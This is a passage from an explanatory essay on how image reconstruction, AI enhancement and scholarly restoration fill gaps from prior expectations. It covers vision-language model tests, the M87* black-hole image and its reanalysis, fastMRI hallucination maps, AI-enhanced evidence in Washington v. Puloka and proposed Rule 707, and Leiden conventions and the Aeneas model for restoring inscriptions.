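One likely reason for this gap is that an eagle is evidence for a particular answer, while an empty space shows only that something is absent. The scoring may also have contributed, because Vankadaru and DuTell left out replies that matched neither the expected answer nor what the image showed. WHOOPS has also been public since 2023, so some of its pictures may have been in the models' training data.

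### When the prior should win

When a picture is poor, a model is sometimes right to rely on what is usual. Suppose that one bicycle in 1,000 has no handlebars, and that a blurred photograph would look the same with or without them. The model can then judge only from how common handlebars are, so it is right to say that the bicycle probably has them, but not that they are clearly visible.

Suppose the photograph is sharp and shows an empty space where the handlebars should be. Such a view might occur in 99% of sharp photographs of bicycles without handlebars, but in only one in 100,000 of bicycles with them, perhaps because of an odd angle. The view is then 99,000 times as likely if the handlebars are missing. The prior odds were 999 to 1 that they were present, so the odds are now about 99 to 1 that they are missing. A model that gave this evidence half its proper weight in log-odds would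 put the probability that they are missing at 24% and would still report handlebars.

The right answer also depends on what the user asks. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) pairs pictures, such as one of a blue strawberry, with a question about either the colour of the strawberry shown or the usual colour of strawberries. "Red" is the correct answer to the second question, even when the strawberry shown is blue.

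If a model gives the same answer when an image is heavily blurred, that doesn't prove it ignored the image. Zhou and colleagues blurred pictures from twelve benchmarks until even the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, about half of the answers stayed the same at every level of blur, and more than 90% of these were correct. The researchers see this as a sign that the benchmark rewards answers that don't depend on visual detail. But if half of the correct answers are "no", a model that reads sharp pictures perfectly and answers "no" whenever it can't make anything out would also keep half of its answers, all of them correct.

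In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a picture contained an object that was there, then blacked out exactly the pixels that showed it. Seven models still said "yes" in 67–94% of cases. That can be a reasonable inference, because a black patch in the shape of a baseball glove could be hiding a glove, just as a cough can hide an "s" in a spoken word. When the researchers instead replaced the object with an unrelated one, nothing in the picture could be hiding it, but six of the models still said "yes" in 27–63% of cases.

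Lan and colleagues also gave the seven models the option of answering "unknown". When noise made up three quarters of the picture, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it in 81% of cases and Gemma-3-12B in 78%, while four others chose it in at most 3%. With no picture, neither Qwen3-VL-32B nor Gemma-3-12B chose "unknown".

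## The black hole image, medical scans and enhanced crime video

A model that answers questions about a photograph starts with a finished picture, but astronomers and hospitals often have to compute the picture from measurements that don't fully determine it. Police sometimes ask software for more detail than a camera recorded. In both cases, the program has to fill in what the instrument did not measure.

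### Two pixels and one measurement

Suppose a picture has only two pixels and an instrument can measure only their sum, which is 10. The pairs (5, 5) and (9, 1) both fit this measurement perfectly. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so any preference has to come from the prior. Someone who expects neighbouring pixels to be alike will choose (5, 5), while someone who expects a dark sky with a few bright stars may choose (9, 1).

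We can split the second picture into a part that affects the measurement and a part that does not:

(9, 1) = (5, 5) + (4, −4)

Adding 4 to one pixel and taking 4 from the other leaves the sum unchanged. Mathematicians call the set of these undetectable changes the null space of the instrument. Here it contains every pair of the form (d, −d). The measurement fixes everything in the picture except d, which the prior has to supply. Brightness cannot be negative, which helps a little by limiting d to between −5 and 5.

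Many reconstruction programs look for the picture with the lowest total penalty:

total penalty = misfit to the measurements + λ × implausibility

The number λ sets how much weight expectation gets. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) explains that choosing a picture this way can amount to finding the one with the highest posterior probability. If implausibility is the squared difference between the two pixels, (5, 5) scores 0 and (9, 1) scores 64. Both have a misfit of 0, so the program chooses (5, 5) however small λ is, and its output doesn't show that (9, 1) fitted equally well.

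Noise can also hide things the instrument does measure. Suppose a second reading records the difference between the pixels, but too faintly to stand out from the noise. The difference is no longer strictly in the null space, but nobody could recover it reliably. Bhadra and colleagues therefore use a "generalized" null space, which includes everything the measurements determine too weakly to be recovered reliably.

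### A black hole seen by seven telescopes

In April 2019, astronomers published the first image of a black hole, M87*, at the centre of the galaxy M87. The image shows a bright ring, about 40 microarcseconds across, around a dark centre. An orange on the Moon would look about that big from Earth.

A single telescope would have to be nearly as wide as the Earth to see such detail at a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres, so the astronomers combined seven telescopes at five sites in Chile, Hawaii, Arizona, Mexico and Spain. Each pair of telescopes measures how strongly the picture contains stripes of one particular width and direction, and the further apart the telescopes are, the finer the stripes. A complete set of these measurements would determine the picture, but five sites make only ten pairs. The Earth's rotation helps, because it changes each pair's position as seen from the galaxy and therefore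 which stripes the pair measures. Even so, the four nights in April 2017 yielded only 18, 25, 7 and 22 scans, each a few minutes long. The stripes that no pair measured belong to the null space.

Each telescope also shifts the apparent position of the stripes by an unknown amount, e. Comparing telescopes 1 and 2 therefore gives the true position plus e₁ − e₂. Adding the results for three telescopes in a triangle removes these errors:

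(e₁ − e₂) + (e₂ − e₃) + (e₃ − e₁) = 0

Astronomers call this sum a closure phase. Closure phases are more reliable than the separate measurements but contain less information, because seven telescopes form 21 pairs and only 15 independent triangles.

The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019) states in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* that images from such data are not unique and always need further assumptions. One is that brightness cannot be negative. Another is the field of view, the patch of sky from which the light is allowed to come. The collaboration warns that a wrongly chosen field can create false structure. In the two-pixel example, if a third pixel outside the frame supplies 4 of the measured 10, an astronomer who leaves it out has to divide all 10 between the two pixels inside.

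### Four separate teams and four simulated objects

Physicists had predicted for decades that a black hole would appear as a dark shadow inside a bright ring, so the astronomers risked seeing a ring because they expected one. To guard against this, they split into four teams, which worked for seven weeks without discussing their images or the quality of the data with each other. Two teams mainly used CLEAN, an established method that builds a picture out of points of light. The other two used newer methods that minimise a total penalty like the one above. All four teams obtained a ring about 40 microarcseconds across that was brighter in the south, but its thickness and the distribution of light around it varied substantially.

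Working separately prevents teams from copying one another, but it does not make their results fully independent, because all four teams had the same gaps in their data and knew the same theory.

The second stage tested for this directly. The collaboration simulated the data that its telescopes would have recorded from four different objects: a ring, a crescent, a filled disk and a pair of blobs. It chose them because all four would produce signals whose strength varies with telescope separation much as the real signal did. The researchers then ran three imaging programs with thousands of combinations of settings:

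| Program | Combinations tried | Combinations kept |
|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP | 1,008 | 30 |
| eht-imaging | 37,500 | 1,572 |
| SMILI | 10,800 | 529 |

The researchers kept a combination only if its images of M87 fitted the real data on all four nights and it reproduced the simulated objects about as sharply as the array's resolution allows. They loosened the first requirement for DIFMAP by allowing for an extra 10% error in the measurements, because its images tended to fail otherwise.

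In the most informative check, the researchers chose settings using only the ring, the crescent and the blobs, then gave the programs the data from the disk. All three programs produced a disk. If they had turned every object into a ring, we could learn nothing from a ring in the M87 image. Because they reproduced both the disk and the two blobs, the ring is good evidence against those alternatives, but weaker evidence against shapes that nobody simulated.

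### A reanalysis without a ring

Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022) proposed such a shape after reanalysing the public data. *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* reports a bright core made up of three features and a jet extending a few thousand microarcseconds from it. Observations of M87 at longer wavelengths also show a core and a jet.

They say the ring appeared because no pair of telescopes measured stripes about 40 microarcseconds apart, which is the ring's diameter, and because the collaboration used a very narrow field of view. They also obtained ring-like pictures from simulated data of a single point of light. This shows that imaging can produce a false ring, but a single point cannot explain the M87 data. It would give an equally strong signal at every telescope separation, whereas the real signal nearly vanishes at two of them.

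The collaboration replied on its website, and Miyoshi, Kato and Makino quote and answer the reply in *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022). The collaboration pointed to four independent analyses that had found the ring with a variety of techniques, in addition to its own three imaging and two modelling techniques, and added that these data do not constrain the large-scale jet. The critics' sequel to their first paper, *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), suggests that the independent rings all come from the pattern that the array itself produces from a point of light. It also describes the core-and-knots image as more consistent with the data than the ring.

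A better fit would be strong evidence if both pictures had equal freedom to fit. According to the collaboration's 2019 paper, the number of independent values in an image is at most:

(width of the field / resolution)²

Two of the collaboration's programs used a field 128 microarcseconds wide. At a resolution of about 25 microarcseconds, that field holds about 26 independent values. A square image wide enough for a jet of 2,000 microarcseconds holds up to 6,400. Because the same measurements have to determine all of these values, a wide image can fit the measurements more closely even though more of its content comes from the prior. The narrow field has its own risk, as the example with the third pixel shows. The collaboration answers that bright features outside its field would have made the signal vary over the night in ways that a narrow image could not fit.

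Later observations have also supported the ring. In January 2024, the collaboration published images from April 2018, after a telescope in Greenland had joined the array. The ring had almost the same diameter, and its brightest part had moved by about 30 degrees. If gaps in the 2017 data had produced the ring, it should have changed when the gaps changed, although most of the telescopes were the same. In 2023, other astronomers published an image at a wavelength of 3.5 millimetres that shows a larger ring and a jet. In their 2024 paper, the critics point to the jet in that image, which has three ridges and emerges from a resolved core.

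The evidence favours a ring of about 40 microarcseconds. Its finer details are less certain, because the four teams already disagreed about them in 2019.

### MRI scans from fewer measurements

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner also measures stripe patterns, in the radio signals from a patient's body. It collects them in sequence, so leaving some out shortens the time the patient has to lie still, but it also leaves the imaging program a larger null space to fill.

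Older programs filled it with simple rules, such as a preference for smooth pictures. Newer ones learn from earlier scans what bodies usually look like. To see how this can remove a structure, suppose that 1,000 training scans all had a measured sum of 10. In 990 of them the two pixels were (5, 5), which is healthy tissue, and in the other ten they were (9, 1), which is a tumour. A program that returns the most probable picture will always show (5, 5). A program trained to keep its average squared error low will return the average picture:

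0.99 × (5, 5) + 0.01 × (9, 1) = (5.04, 4.96)

Either way, the tumour disappears from the scans of all ten patients who have one. The prior is correct here, and the program is right about 99% of patients, but all its errors are on the patients the scan was meant to help find. If the training scans had come from a cancer clinic where most patients had (9, 1), the same program would add tumours to healthy people's scans.

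Bhadra and colleagues wanted to separate errors of this kind from ordinary noise. Suppose the true pixels are (9, 1), noise raises the measured sum from 10 to 12, and the program returns (3, 9). An ordinary error map subtracts the truth from the result and shows (−6, 8). Their method splits this in two:

(−6, 8) = (1, 1) + (−7, 7)

The first part comes from the noisy measurement. The second lies in the null space, so the program's prior must have caused it. Bhadra and colleagues call this second part a hallucination, and a picture of such errors a hallucination map.

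Making the map requires the true picture, so it can be made only for simulations and for patients who have also had a full scan. For any other patient, a program can calculate how much of the picture lies in the null space, but not whether that part is right. By this definition, a correct guess is not a hallucination. A program that returned (9, 1) would still have supplied the (4, −4) from its prior, just as the kitchen listener supplied the "p" in "peel", and a radiologist looking at the scan could not tell that it had.

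*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020) describes the best-known test of such programs, a competition to reconstruct brain scans from a fraction of the usual measurements. Six radiologists judged how well the entries showed disease. Their opinions were mixed for scans made from an eighth of the measurements and for a separate track that tested the programs on unfamiliar data.

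Many of the top programs had produced false features. According to a later review, *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), some of these made abnormal structures look normal, and the usual measures of image quality did not detect these errors. One such measure, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of the reconstruction with the same patches of the full scan and averages the results. In a 320-by-320-pixel image, a lesion five pixels across covers about 0.02% of the area, so losing it would hardly change the average.

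The review lists unfamiliar patients and scanners as one cause of false features, but it also cites theoretical work by Gottschling and colleagues on false features in scans that resemble the training data, as the scans of the ten patients in the example do.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) studies errors that no program can avoid, however well it has learned. If two different bodies produce the same measurements, a program that returns one picture must be wrong about at least one of them. For (5, 5) and (9, 1), the best compromise is (7, 3), which is wrong by 2 in each pixel for both. Finding such pairs in real scans would show where a radiologist should be careful. The researchers looked for them among single-coil scans in the fastMRI collection, but even the scans with the closest measurements did not meet their condition for differing only by noise. This does not rule out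 such pairs, because the collection contains a limited number of patients, and a dangerous pair could consist of a patient with a small tumour and the same patient without it, which no collection would include.

### Many faces that fit one blurred photograph

Enlarging a photograph also creates a null space. If software replaces each pixel with four smaller ones, the original pixel determines only their average, which leaves three of the four values open.

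*PULSE* (2020) can turn a 16 by 16 pixel image of a face into one of 1,024 by 1,024, so each original pixel becomes 4,096 new ones. It searches the faces that an image generator can produce until it finds one that, when shrunk, matches the original photograph. A search from a different starting point can end with a different person's face that matches the photograph just as well.

In June 2020, people gave the program a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man. The result fitted the data, since shrinking it produced roughly the same pixels. The error came from the generator's prior, which made white faces more likely than others.

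When police publish an enhanced photograph of a suspect, they ask the public to recognise features that may have come from such a prior. In September 2026, a sheriff's office in North Carolina withdrew an enhanced photograph it had posted to identify people connected with a break-in at a speedway. Sheriff Drew Robinson then announced that the office would stop using AI to enhance photographs of suspects, as Weston (2026) reports in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence to enhance*.

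When a suspect is unknown, nobody can compare the enhanced face with the real one. A mistake by Auckland police the same month was easier to check because it involved a bass guitar. According to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), officers had recovered a stolen Fender worth $4,299, and a staff member used AI on a photograph that looked too blurry. The software put the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, on the instrument. People who knew guitars noticed at once and mocked the valuation. Both logos presumably fitted the blur, and the software added the wrong one. It could have invented a wrong nose or jawline just as easily, but nobody could have spotted that error without knowing the person's face.

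### The enhanced video in Washington v. Puloka

A Washington state court faced this question in 2024 in the case of Joshua Puloka, who was accused of murdering three people in a shooting at a bar near Seattle in 2021. He said that he had tried to calm a confrontation, fired in self-defence and hit bystanders by accident. The original phone video, which showed about ten seconds of the shooting, was already in evidence. The defence also wanted to show the jury a sharper version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*.

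The videographer who made the enhanced video considered the original blurred, blocky and low in resolution. He used a Topaz Labs editing program that film-makers use to improve footage. According to ZDNET's *In a first of its kind ruling, a US judge bars using AI-enhanced video*, the result had 16 times more pixels than the original. If each original pixel became 16, the recording determined at most one in every 16 pixel values within a single frame. Neighbouring frames can supply some real detail, since a moving camera records a scene from slightly different positions. But the finished video does not show which details came from other frames and which from the software's training. A Topaz Labs spokesperson said the company strongly recommends against using its AI for forensic or legal purposes.

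Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version on 29 March 2024. Washington uses the Frye test, under which a court admits a new technique's results only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that the judge took this community to be forensic video analysts, who had not accepted the software, although the defence could point to its popularity in film-making. Gizmodo quotes the judge as writing that the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes a further worry that the video could muddle eyewitness testimony and cause a "trial within a trial" about the software.

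The best argument for admitting such a video is that it may help jurors notice what the original already contains, as a magnifying glass would. Australian courts justify police transcripts of unclear recordings in much the same way. The objection to both is that jurors cannot tell whether they are being helped to perceive the recording or given content that somebody else has supplied. The defence lost little real evidence when the video was excluded, because the jury could still watch everything the phone had recorded. One trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, though, and Puloka's lawyers had at least called a witness whom the prosecution could question about the method.

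### The proposed rule for AI evidence without an expert

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods, and this applies to any AI the expert relies on. The law is less clear when a party offers an AI's output without an expert, for example through an officer who ran the program but does not know how it works.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same standards to the output. The judiciary published a first version for comment in August 2025. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the response as mixed. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some wanted an expert in every case, while others thought unbiased tests of a program could be enough. A few commentators didn't think courts had a problem yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and others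 replied that courts already had one, especially in criminal cases.

In May 2026 the committee revised the text to refer to "artificial intelligence", require notice to the other side, and ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider whether the training data suit the case and whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions. Both questions concern the system's prior, which may be poor for a dark bar if the program was trained on film sets.

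The committee decided not to publish the revised version for comment yet. It wanted technology experts to examine the draft first and help decide whether a rule was necessary, and it scheduled a symposium for October 2026. The rule is not in force, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

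Still, the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator, in an abstract that Solum (2026) posted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. His article seeks a solution in hearsay law, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

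Rule 707 would not apply to some of the cases above, even if it were in force. Puloka's video was offered in a state court with an expert witness. The photographs from North Carolina and Auckland were never offered at a trial, and rules of evidence don't govern what police post online.

### What each field checked

| Picture | What people could compare it with | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| M87 black hole | Simulated objects | Agreement between separate teams, fit to the data, recovery of four different shapes |
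| fastMRI scans | The full scan of the same patient | Similarity scores and radiologists' judgement |
| Puloka video | The original video | Acceptance by forensic video analysts |

Checking whether a picture fits the data is the easiest test, but it reveals the least about the filled-in content. A poor fit is a reason to reject a picture, but every pair of pixels that adds up to 10 passes, and so does every face that PULSE finds. Testing the null space requires an object whose true appearance is known. MRI researchers could use full scans for this, but their similarity scores were averages that barely reflected the small features that matter most to a patient. Astronomers had no other way to photograph the black hole, so they tested their methods on simulated objects, including some that did not look like the ring they expected.

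Under the Frye test, a judge considers whether specialists accept a method. That is reasonable when the judge cannot evaluate the software, but it does not show a jury how often the method is wrong. To measure that, forensic analysts could borrow the astronomers' approach. They could film actors in good quality, some holding a gun and others a phone, reduce the footage to the quality of a bystander's video, and enhance it. Suppose a gun appeared in 90% of the enhanced clips of guns and 60% of the enhanced clips of phones. An enhanced video would then be only 1.5 times as likely to show a gun when the person held one as when they held a phone, however sharp the image looked. A juror who started at even odds should put the probability of a real gun at 60%. A juror who had already taken the original video into account should move less, because the enhanced version comes from the same recording.

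## Restored inscriptions and the marking of inferred content

The enhanced video from Puloka's case did not show which details the software had added. Scholars who publish damaged inscriptions also fill in missing content, but they print marks around it. Dow (1969), in *Conventions in Editing*, estimated that on average less than half of a Greek inscription survives, excluding one large class of gravestones.

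Most editors use the Leiden conventions, a set of signs that classical scholars agreed on at a meeting in Leiden in 1931.

### What the Leiden signs record

An altar from Mainz in Germany can serve as an example. Lucius Maiorius Cogitatus, a soldier on a governor's staff, dedicated it in AD 211 to the Aufanian goddesses and the guardian spirit of the place, for the health and safety of himself and his family. The stone is undamaged. But suppose that two words had broken off and that only traces remained of the first letter of *salute* ("health"). An editor might then print the opening like this:

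Deab(us) Aufan(is) et Tutelae [loci pro] ṣalute

| Sign | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Round brackets | Deab(us) | The stone has only DEAB, and the editor has written out the abbreviation |
| Square brackets | [loci pro] | No trace of these letters survives, and the editor has supplied them |
| Dot under a letter | ṣ | Traces survive, but they do not identify the letter by themselves |
| Dots in square brackets | [.......] | Seven letters are missing, and the editor has supplied none |
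| Dashes in square brackets | [- - -] | An unknown number of letters is missing, and the editor has supplied none |

Editions differ slightly in how they mark lost letters. The University of Waterloo's *Greek Epigraphy* uses one dot for each lost letter, while IRT2009's *Epigraphic Conventions*, from an online edition of inscriptions, uses "c. 4" inside the brackets for about four lost characters and a question mark for an unknown number. Angle brackets are easier to misread. Dow complains that Greek editors used them for most of a century around letters to delete, but since about 1932 have usually used them around letters to add.

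A dot marks a letter whose surviving traces fit more than one reading, so the editor has relied on expectation to choose between them. Dow wants editors to judge each letter as if it stood alone. If the middle of a round Greek letter has worn away, it could be an omicron or a theta, so it gets a dot even in a word where only omicron makes sense. Trismegistos' *TM 13074*, a database text of a papyrus, similarly explains dotted letters as legible only in context. Brackets mark letters that left no traces, although the size of the gap may still rule out some words.

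Herbert Youtie, who spent his career reading papyri, doubted that editors place these signs reliably. *Text and Context in Transcribing Papyri* (Youtie, 1966) describes how an editor reads what is clear, predicts the rest from the meaning, and checks the prediction against the ink. This process produces both true and false readings, so an editor can be completely confident in a false one and leave out the dots. Editors also disagree about which letters deserve a dot, and Youtie adds that even the same editor's judgment changes from one day to the next. He concludes that the dots record an editor's reaction to the writing and do not guarantee a true copy.

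An editor can look at the papyrus again with a different word in mind, but nobody can do this with the blind spot, where nothing in the experience shows which part the brain supplied.

### History from square brackets

In 1989 the historian Ernst Badian warned in "History from 'square brackets'" that historians were using restored words as evidence. His example was a broken inscription from Philippi in northern Greece, which records how Alexander the Great settled a land dispute between the city and its Thracian neighbours.

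The third line mentions an embassy to Alexander, with a gap before his name. Editors had filled the gap with "to King", and the historian N. G. L. Hammond considered this almost certain. He then cited the inscription to support a theory that the Macedonians officially called their rulers "king" before about 331 BC. Badian replied in *Alexander and Philippi* (1993) that "to" could just as well have stood directly before Alexander's name, with something else in the rest of the gap. He objected that all the evidence for the theory came from restorations that scholars had made because they already believed it, though he thought a new inscription might confirm it the next day. He compared this use of restorations to a conjuror's trick, in which a palmed card is bound to appear when the conjuror wants it.

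If an editor restored a title because a theory predicted it, a historian who cites that title as evidence for the theory is counting the same expectation twice. Similarly, a juror who hears a phrase in a recording because a detective's transcript suggested it has not independently confirmed the transcript.

Miltiades Hatzopoulos restored the first line of the same inscription to include the words "from Persis", the Persian heartland. On that basis he dated the text to 330 BC and concluded that Alexander considered his campaign finished after taking Persepolis and meant to go home. No other document records such a plan. In his edition the phrase appears, in Greek letters, as [ek Pe]ṛṣịḍ[os], with every letter either bracketed or dotted.

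In *Der König kehrt zurück?*, Bettermann (2025) checked the line against a scan of a paper impression, because the fragments have been missing since the Second World War. He found that the last of the four visible letters is probably not a "d", since its lower stroke sits too high. Without that letter, he argues, nothing supports the date of 330 BC or the plan to go home. He suggests the word might be *krisis*, "decision". In another 2025 article, Paul Iversen rejects "Persis" for the same reason but reads the traces as part of an ambassador's name, perhaps Tharsias. Badian had also proposed "Persis" in 1989, though only as one possibility.

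Hatzopoulos knew which letters were doubtful because he had marked them himself. The marks were accurate and showed Bettermann what to check, but they did not make the conclusion more cautious. Restorations can also support one another. Iversen keeps "king" in the third line and uses it to estimate that lines averaged 34 letters, and that estimate affects which restorations fit in other gaps. Bettermann objects that the title was optional, so the estimate rests on a word that may never have been there.

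### Certain and doubtful restorations look alike

Square brackets are part of the problem because they cover everything from a missing letter in a common word to a guess. Dow describes two schools of thought. The German editor Johannes Kirchner tried to print only restorations he considered certain. Benjamin Meritt, an American, thought editors should also print conjectures that gave the probable sense, because the brackets would protect an intelligent reader.

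In a list of the payments that Athens received from its allies in 443/2 BC, Meritt and his collaborators restored 18 lines of cities and amounts where not one letter or numeral survives. Dow accepts that these cities probably paid, but he distinguishes restoring a formula, where a mistake does little harm, from restoring a fact. A drought or a revolt could have reduced any of those payments, and restoring the amounts means tacitly asserting that nothing of the kind happened.

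Dow also thought that free restoration would backfire, because a reader who cannot tell good restorations from bad ones has to check them all or trust none. One historian had told him that he accepted "only what is on the stone". Dow proposed putting a small question mark inside the brackets for restorations that are probable but not certain, and moving mere suggestions to the commentary.

### Aeneas and its ranked suggestions

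In July 2025 Yannis Assael, Thea Sommerschield and colleagues published Aeneas, an AI model that restores Latin inscriptions. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), they trained it on more than 176,000 inscriptions. The user enters the surviving text, with the gap marked, and can add a photograph. The model turns the text into a list of numbers that captures its wording, date and place of origin, and uses the list to find similar inscriptions, which historians call parallels. Separate parts of the network then propose missing text, a date and a province. The user gets several possible restorations of the gap, ranked by probability, and can see which parts of the input influenced them.

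For gaps of up to ten characters, the right text was among the model's top 20 suggestions 73% of the time. When the model was not given the length of the gap, this fell to 58%. The difference gives some idea of how much evidence the length of a gap provides. For the other 27% of gaps of known length, a historian could read all 20 suggestions, however plausible, and not find the right one.

The researchers tested Aeneas on the Mainz altar after removing *loci pro*. *The emperor's new clothes* (2025), a sceptical blog post, reviews Aeneas's five suggestions. The first left the space after *Tutelae* blank, the second was correct, and the third and fourth put the abbreviations *Aug* and *sacr* there. Four of the five included *pro*. The post calls this a poor result because any competent student would have supplied *pro*. In one large database, *pro* comes before *salute* in 2,920 of 2,976 cases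 (98%).

The complaint about *pro* is fair, but a ranked list is still useful here because the two missing words are not equally certain. *Pro* belongs to a formula, while *loci* determines whose guardian spirit Cogitatus was honouring. A conventional edition would print [loci pro] and mark both words the same way. Adding Dow's question mark would give [loci? pro], and the list from Aeneas also shows the competing words.

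To test whether Aeneas helps historians, the researchers gave 23 of them tasks based on 60 inscriptions. The historians worked first alone, then with either the model's parallels or both its parallels and its predictions. Scimex's *AI could help us decipher fragmented ancient texts* reports that they found the suggested context useful in 90% of cases and that their confidence in key tasks rose by 44%. Nature Asia reports that historians working with Aeneas restored texts and identified their origin better than either historians or the model alone. Some of the improvement may have come from the historians seeing the same inscription a second time.

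### Could fluent suggestions make the habit worse?

Aeneas avoids one cause of Badian's problem, since its restorations aren't shaped by a wish to defend a theory about Alexander. It also offers alternatives where an editor might print a single restoration, and it can offer alternative dates. Historians disagree about when the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements was written. Aeneas's date estimate had two peaks, a small one around 10 to 1 BC and a larger one between AD 10 and 20, which match the two main views. Assael told Science News that this is "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty".

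The risk comes when a historian publishes one suggestion. Readers then don't see the alternatives, and the Leiden signs cannot show that a program proposed the words or what probability it assigned them. The historian may also be more confident than before. That is fine if accuracy has risen to match, as it did to some extent in the study, where the researchers could check each answer against a known text. In ordinary work the missing piece of stone rarely turns up, so a convincing error can stay in print for decades.

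A program that learns from usage may also give a misleading answer to the question a historian is asking. DeepMind has upgraded Ithaca, a sister model for Greek, with the same technology. Given the gap before Alexander's name, it might well suggest "King", because inscriptions from later in his reign use the title. That would be a sensible prediction of the missing word, but it would not be evidence about whether people used the title earlier, which was the point in dispute.

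The training data could create another loop. Databases of inscriptions contain editors' restorations alongside the surviving letters. If a model is trained on both without distinguishing them, it may propose a phrase because earlier scholars often restored it, and then retrieve their restorations as parallels. Historians would need to check that the relevant words in a parallel survive on the stone.

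The study measured how well historians restored, dated and placed inscriptions, but not whether they or readers of their editions would later treat a suggestion as a source. So we do not know whether Aeneas will strengthen that habit. I expect this to depend less on the model than on whether editors publish its list of alternatives with the text.

### Repairs that visitors can recognise

Conservators of old buildings follow a stricter rule than editors. Under the Venice Charter, which an international congress of architects and conservators adopted in 1964, restoration "must stop at the point where conjecture begins". Replacements for missing parts must fit in with the whole but remain distinguishable from the original, so that they do not falsify the historical evidence.

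The stricter rule for rebuilding makes sense because conjectural stonework is harder to ignore or undo than a bracketed word, which a doubtful reader can skip. Visitors to a rebuilt tower cannot easily picture the ruin, even if they distrust the reconstruction.

In the 1940s, Cesare Brandi and his colleagues in Rome developed *tratteggio*, a technique for restoring paintings in which restorers fill areas of missing paint with fine vertical lines of colour. The lines blend into the picture from a normal viewing distance, but up close anybody can see where the original paint stops. The lines mark exactly the restored area, and nobody can remove them without removing the restoration. In a small photograph of the painting, however, the lines are too fine to see.

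### Marks for transcripts and image descriptions

Several features of these older systems would be useful in an AI model's transcript. The transcript should mark the exact words that the program supplied. A general warning about possible errors also covers the words that came through clearly, so it doesn't tell a reader which words to check.

The transcript should also include the basis for each supplied word and the main alternatives. Lip movements that match a word are a much better reason to supply it than the fact that people often say it, but either can lead to the same bracketed word.

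Finally, the marks have to survive copying. In 1909 an encyclopedia article by J. Oehler quoted two Athenian inscriptions as mentioning "elected" overseers of the law courts, without any brackets. Dow checked the sources and found that an earlier scholar had supplied all of the word "elected" except its last letter. An editor whom Oehler cited in support had explicitly rejected the restoration. Colours and pop-up notes are even easier to lose than brackets, because they vanish when somebody pastes the words into an email. Hidden labels in the file are still useful because they would let a search program leave out restored text, but the visible text needs its own marks.

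Suppose that a doctor leaves a voice message about a medicine, and that a cough and a slamming door cover parts of it. In the transcript below, a question mark means doubt and square brackets mean that no speech was audible:

Take fifteen? milligrams [twice?] a day with [… 1 s] and come back on Friday. [no speech, 6 s]

| Marked part | What the recording contains | Basis for the words | Alternatives |
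|---|---|---|---|
| fifteen? | A voice partly covered by a cough | The sound favours "fifteen" over "fifty" by 7 to 3 | fifty |
| [twice?] | A slam that would hide any speech | Common instructions for medicines | once, three times |
| [… 1 s] | A slam that would hide any speech | No words supplied | |
| [no speech, 6 s] | A quiet room | No words supplied | |

The last two rows distinguish a gap that may have contained speech from a silence that did not. The row for silence is the most important one for programs like Whisper, because they tend to produce text in both cases.

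The first row gives a likelihood ratio instead of a probability, so that readers can combine it with what they know. Suppose a pharmacist knows that doctors prescribe 50 milligrams of this medicine nine times as often as 15. The odds for "fifteen" are then:

1/9 × 7/3 = 7/27, or 21%

The pharmacist should consider "fifty" more likely and call the doctor. The pharmacist could not have made this calculation from a word-confidence score of 70%, because that score already includes the program's prior probabilities for the words.

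An image description could use similar marks. It would first state whether an image had arrived, which would prevent mirages. For a photograph of a bicycle behind a parked van, it could then describe the back wheel as visible and put the front wheel in brackets, noting that the van hides it and that bicycles normally have one. If nothing blocked the view of where the front wheel should be and no wheel was there, adding one in brackets would not be justified.

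All this assumes that a program can identify which words it supplied. Editors do this, imperfectly, by comparing their text with the stone. A program could similarly check whether a word remains as probable when the sound is replaced with silence, as the lip-reading system described earlier does when it chooses between candidates. But this check only measures how much the sound influenced that program. If the program misidentified a clear word, it would leave the error unmarked, just as Youtie's confident editors omitted their dots.

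### Do readers take notice?

Even accurate marks don't help readers who ignore them. The classicist David Sedley coined the term "bracket blindness" for scholars who overlook the brackets and build interpretations on words that may never have been in the text. These scholars have years of training in what the brackets mean, so we should not expect untrained readers to do better with a new symbol.

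Experiments with AI answers are somewhat more encouraging. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still relied too much on some wrong answers. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

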